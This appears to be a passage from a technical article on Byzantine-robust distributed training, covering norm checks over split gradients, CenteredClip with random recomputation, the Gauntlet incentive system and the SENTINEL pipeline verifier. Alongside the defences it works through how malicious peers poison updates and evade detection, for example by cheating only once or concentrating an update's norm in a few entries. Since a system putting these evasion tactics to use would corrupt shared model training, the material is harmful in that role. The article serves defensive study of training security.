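Large training runs often have no central server, because a single machine could not receive every full update. In Butterfly All-Reduce, a common scheme, n peers each cut their gradient into n pieces. Peer 1 collects the first piece from every peer, averages these pieces and sends the result back. Peer 2 does the same with the second pieces, and so on. Each peer therefore receives only one piece of every other peer's gradient.

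The peers can still compute every norm, because squared norms add across pieces that don't overlap:

‖u‖² = ‖u[1]‖² + ‖u[2]‖² + … + ‖u[n]‖²

If four peers hold pieces of an update with norms 4, 12, 12 and 36, the squares add up to 1,600, so the whole update has norm 40. Each peer needs to publish only one number per update, and everyone can then compute the same median and ratios.

The same formula works when a data centre splits a gradient across several machines, with two precautions. If every machine holds a copy of some parameters, the sum of squares must count them only once. The machines must also compute this sum before they average the gradients of different workers. Training software often computes the norm of the average, which can show that a gradient is too large but not which worker sent it.

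These figures are reliable only if the peers report them truthfully. If the peer holding the piece of norm 36 is an accomplice and reports 0, the total falls from 40 to 17.4. Malicious peers can also exaggerate the norms of honest updates to get them rejected. To make the reports checkable, the sender can publish a hash of each piece, a short fingerprint that changes when the data change. A third peer can later request the piece, check it against the hash and recompute its norm.

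### CenteredClip and random recomputation

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a full protocol built on hashes. It assumes that fewer than half of the peers are malicious and that everyone can access the training data. A public random seed determines each peer's batch, so any peer can repeat another's calculation.

Instead of taking a plain average, the peer responsible for a piece uses a rule called CenteredClip. It looks for the vector x that satisfies

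Σ (g_i − x) · min(1, R / ‖g_i − x‖) = 0

where g_i is the piece from peer i and R is a fixed radius. Pieces within R of x count in full, and those further away count as if they were at distance R. Ordinary clipping limits the distance from zero, whereas CenteredClip limits the distance from the centre of the round.

For example, if the pieces are the single numbers 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 40, with R = 1, the result is x = 1.2, compared with a plain average of 8.76 and an honest average of 0.95. The four honest numbers lie a total of 1.0 below x, and the attacker's 40 counts as 1.0 above it. The result would still be 1.2 if the attacker sent 4,000.

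The radius R applies to each piece separately, so an attacker can use the full radius in all n pieces. Because squared norms add, the total distance can reach R√n, or 4R with 16 peers. An operator who converts a limit for whole updates into a radius for pieces should allow for this factor of √n.

One round of the protocol has these steps:

1. Each peer computes its gradient, publishes a hash of every piece and sends the pieces to the peers responsible for them.
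2. Those peers run CenteredClip, publish hashes of the results and send the results to everyone.
3. The peers jointly draw a random direction. Each publishes the inner product of this direction with its own term in the CenteredClip equation. For each piece, these numbers must add up to zero, so a false result will almost certainly show.
4. Randomly chosen validators skip their next gradient calculation, and each recomputes the gradient of one random peer.
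5. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation. They ban the accused peer if the report is true and the accuser if it is false.

CenteredClip limits the damage an attacker can do in each round, and recomputation limits how many rounds the attacker lasts. In a group of 50 peers with ten attackers and five validators per round, any given attacker has about a 5/50 · 40/50, or 8%, chance of being checked by an honest validator. An attacker who cheats in every round will more likely than not be caught within nine rounds, but one who cheats only once has a 92% chance of escaping. With the push of 0.06N per round from the earlier example, a persistent attacker would move the model by about 0.75N on average before being banned. The validators use a tenth of the group's computing power.

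Each peer's extra communication grows with the square of the number of peers but not with the size of the model. For 100 peers, it is on the order of 10,000 numbers, which is negligible next to a gradient with a billion entries. Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol on CIFAR-10 images and on training the language model ALBERT-large, with almost half of the peers malicious.

The hash comparison requires two peers to compute the same gradient down to the last bit. Some common routines give slightly different results each time they run, so the operator would have to use deterministic software and similar hardware, or honest peers could be banned. The protocol also can't be used with private data.

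### Open participation with Gauntlet

Recomputation is also unsuitable when participants can choose how they train. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 20,000-round training run for a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, open to anyone who registered on a blockchain. Participants earned tokens for useful updates and could process extra data or change their settings to earn more. They posted compressed updates in storage that everyone could read, so norms were easy to measure, but it was hard to decide whose updates to use.

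The system, called Gauntlet, begins with fast checks. Validators check that an update arrives on time and has the right format. Each peer also sends two values from every tensor (block of weights) in its copy of the model, and the validator measures how far these values differ from its own. If the average difference exceeds three training steps, the peer is out of date. Each failed check multiplies part of the peer's score by 0.75.

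The loss test, which takes more compute, covers five peers per round. The validator takes a small step along a peer's update and measures how much the loss falls on random training data and on data assigned only to that peer. The loss should fall more on the assigned data, unless the peer copied someone else's update. Because loss scores vary a lot between rounds, Gauntlet converts them into rankings and uses these to update a long-term rating for each peer, as in competitive games. Only the 15 peers with the highest scores contribute to the model.

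Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that one huge update could ruin the average before the sender's score drops. They therefore divide each compressed update by its own norm, so that all 15 have norm 1. This rescaling needs no threshold or reference. It relies on peers training on random samples of the same dataset, which should make honest norms similar. After averaging, the system keeps only the sign of each entry, so every weight moves by the same amount.

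Taking signs alone would not be enough. If 14 honest peers send 0.01 for some entry and an attacker sends −1, the sum is −0.86 and the attacker decides the sign. Even with equal norms, an attacker can control a few entries. Suppose uncompressed updates have a million entries and a typical honest entry is 0.001 in size. An attacker who puts its whole norm into 1,000 entries makes each one 0.032 in size, while the 14 honest peers can add up to only 0.014. The attacker then decides the sign of those entries, though each weight still moves by only one ordinary step.

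The paper suggests that badly scaled updates will often do poorly in the loss test. This seems doubtful, because the validator also reduces an update to its signs before testing it, and multiplying the update by 40 doesn't change them. Gauntlet's protection against scaling therefore appears to come almost entirely from dividing by the norm.

### Pipeline parallelism and SENTINEL

When a model is too large for one participant's machine, pipeline parallelism divides its layers into stages and gives each worker one stage. Each worker receives activations, the intermediate results for a batch, from the previous stage and passes its own to the next. During training, gradients with respect to these activations are passed back through the stages. If a worker sends a corrupted vector, the next worker uses it directly in its calculation, without averaging it with other vectors, which would dilute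 it.

Mohaghegh Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifiers between the stages. Several workers run copies of each stage on different batches. The verifier keeps a running average of their activation vectors:

m_t = ρm_{t−1} + (1 − ρ) · (average activation vector at step t)

with ρ = 0.9 for activations, and a similar average with ρ = 0.8 for gradients. It compares each new vector with the running average using four measures, and flags the worker if any of them is out of range.

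| Measure | Does multiplying the vector by 40 change it? |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | Yes |
| Euclidean distance after standardising both vectors | No |
| Share of entries with opposite signs | No |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the distributions of values along random directions | Yes |

None of the four measures is a norm ratio, although two respond to magnitude. Standardising a vector subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation, which removes any positive scaling factor. In tests against mixed attacks, the best single measure, the mean absolute difference, had an F1 score of 79%, compared with 88% for all four together.

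Each limit depends on the deviations recorded over the last 100 steps. The verifier flags a value that lies more than k times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) from their median. The system adjusts k to keep the false alarm rate at a chosen level, such as 1%. If the deviations are normally distributed, k = 1.5 would flag about 4% of honest values for each measure, and a 1% rate would require a k of about 1.9. The system bans a worker after five violations, or at once if a deviation is 100 times the limit, and drops a violation from the count after 100 steps without another. The first 1,000 steps must involve only honest workers.

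The main experiments trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model with 128 workers, divided into 16 stages of eight. Two of the eight workers in each stage were malicious. Without an attack, the final validation loss was 3.82.

| Attack | F1 | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.809 | 11.761 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94% | 3.841 | 7.675 |
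| Activations multiplied by −1 | 100% | 3.824 | 4.109 |
| Gradients replaced by random values | 100% | 3.818 | 9.595 |
| Gradients multiplied by −1 | 0% | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0% | 3.990 | 3.982 |

Across more than 75 attack setups, SENTINEL caught the more harmful attacks more often. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that the attacks it misses have little effect, but a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means the model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability on average, and these runs lasted only 5,000 steps. The scaling attack in this comparison used only a factor of −1, which leaves the norm unchanged, so the results don't show how well SENTINEL detects enlarged vectors.

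In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, SENTINEL found 69% of the attackers, and 95% of the workers it flagged were malicious. The loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. A smaller model ran with 256 workers. Results were less consistent for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. When attackers sent old activations, only 37.5% of the workers flagged in that model were malicious.

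The method needs an honest majority in every stage, which is hard to guarantee with only eight workers per stage. The experiments placed exactly two or three attackers in each stage, but if 32 attackers were assigned at random among 128 workers, the chance that they made up at least half of some stage would be more than 80%. For the paper's own guarantee on random assignment to hold with 99% probability, there can be no attackers unless each stage has at least 16 workers.

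SENTINEL also doesn't check the weight gradients that workers in the same stage average with one another. A norm-ratio test can check these gradients, using a separate median for each stage.

### What each setting allows

| Setting | Who can read an individual update | Reference | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Only its sender | Median of reported norms, or an update on public data | Limit announced before the proofs, such as 1.5 times the median |
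| Peers that average pieces | Each peer reads one piece | Median of norms rebuilt from the pieces, or the centre found by CenteredClip | Multiple of the median, or a fixed radius for each piece |
| Open participation with Gauntlet | Everyone | The update's own norm | None, since every update gets norm 1 |
| Pipeline parallelism | Verifiers read activations and their gradients | Running average of past vectors | Multiple of the interquartile range over the last 100 steps |
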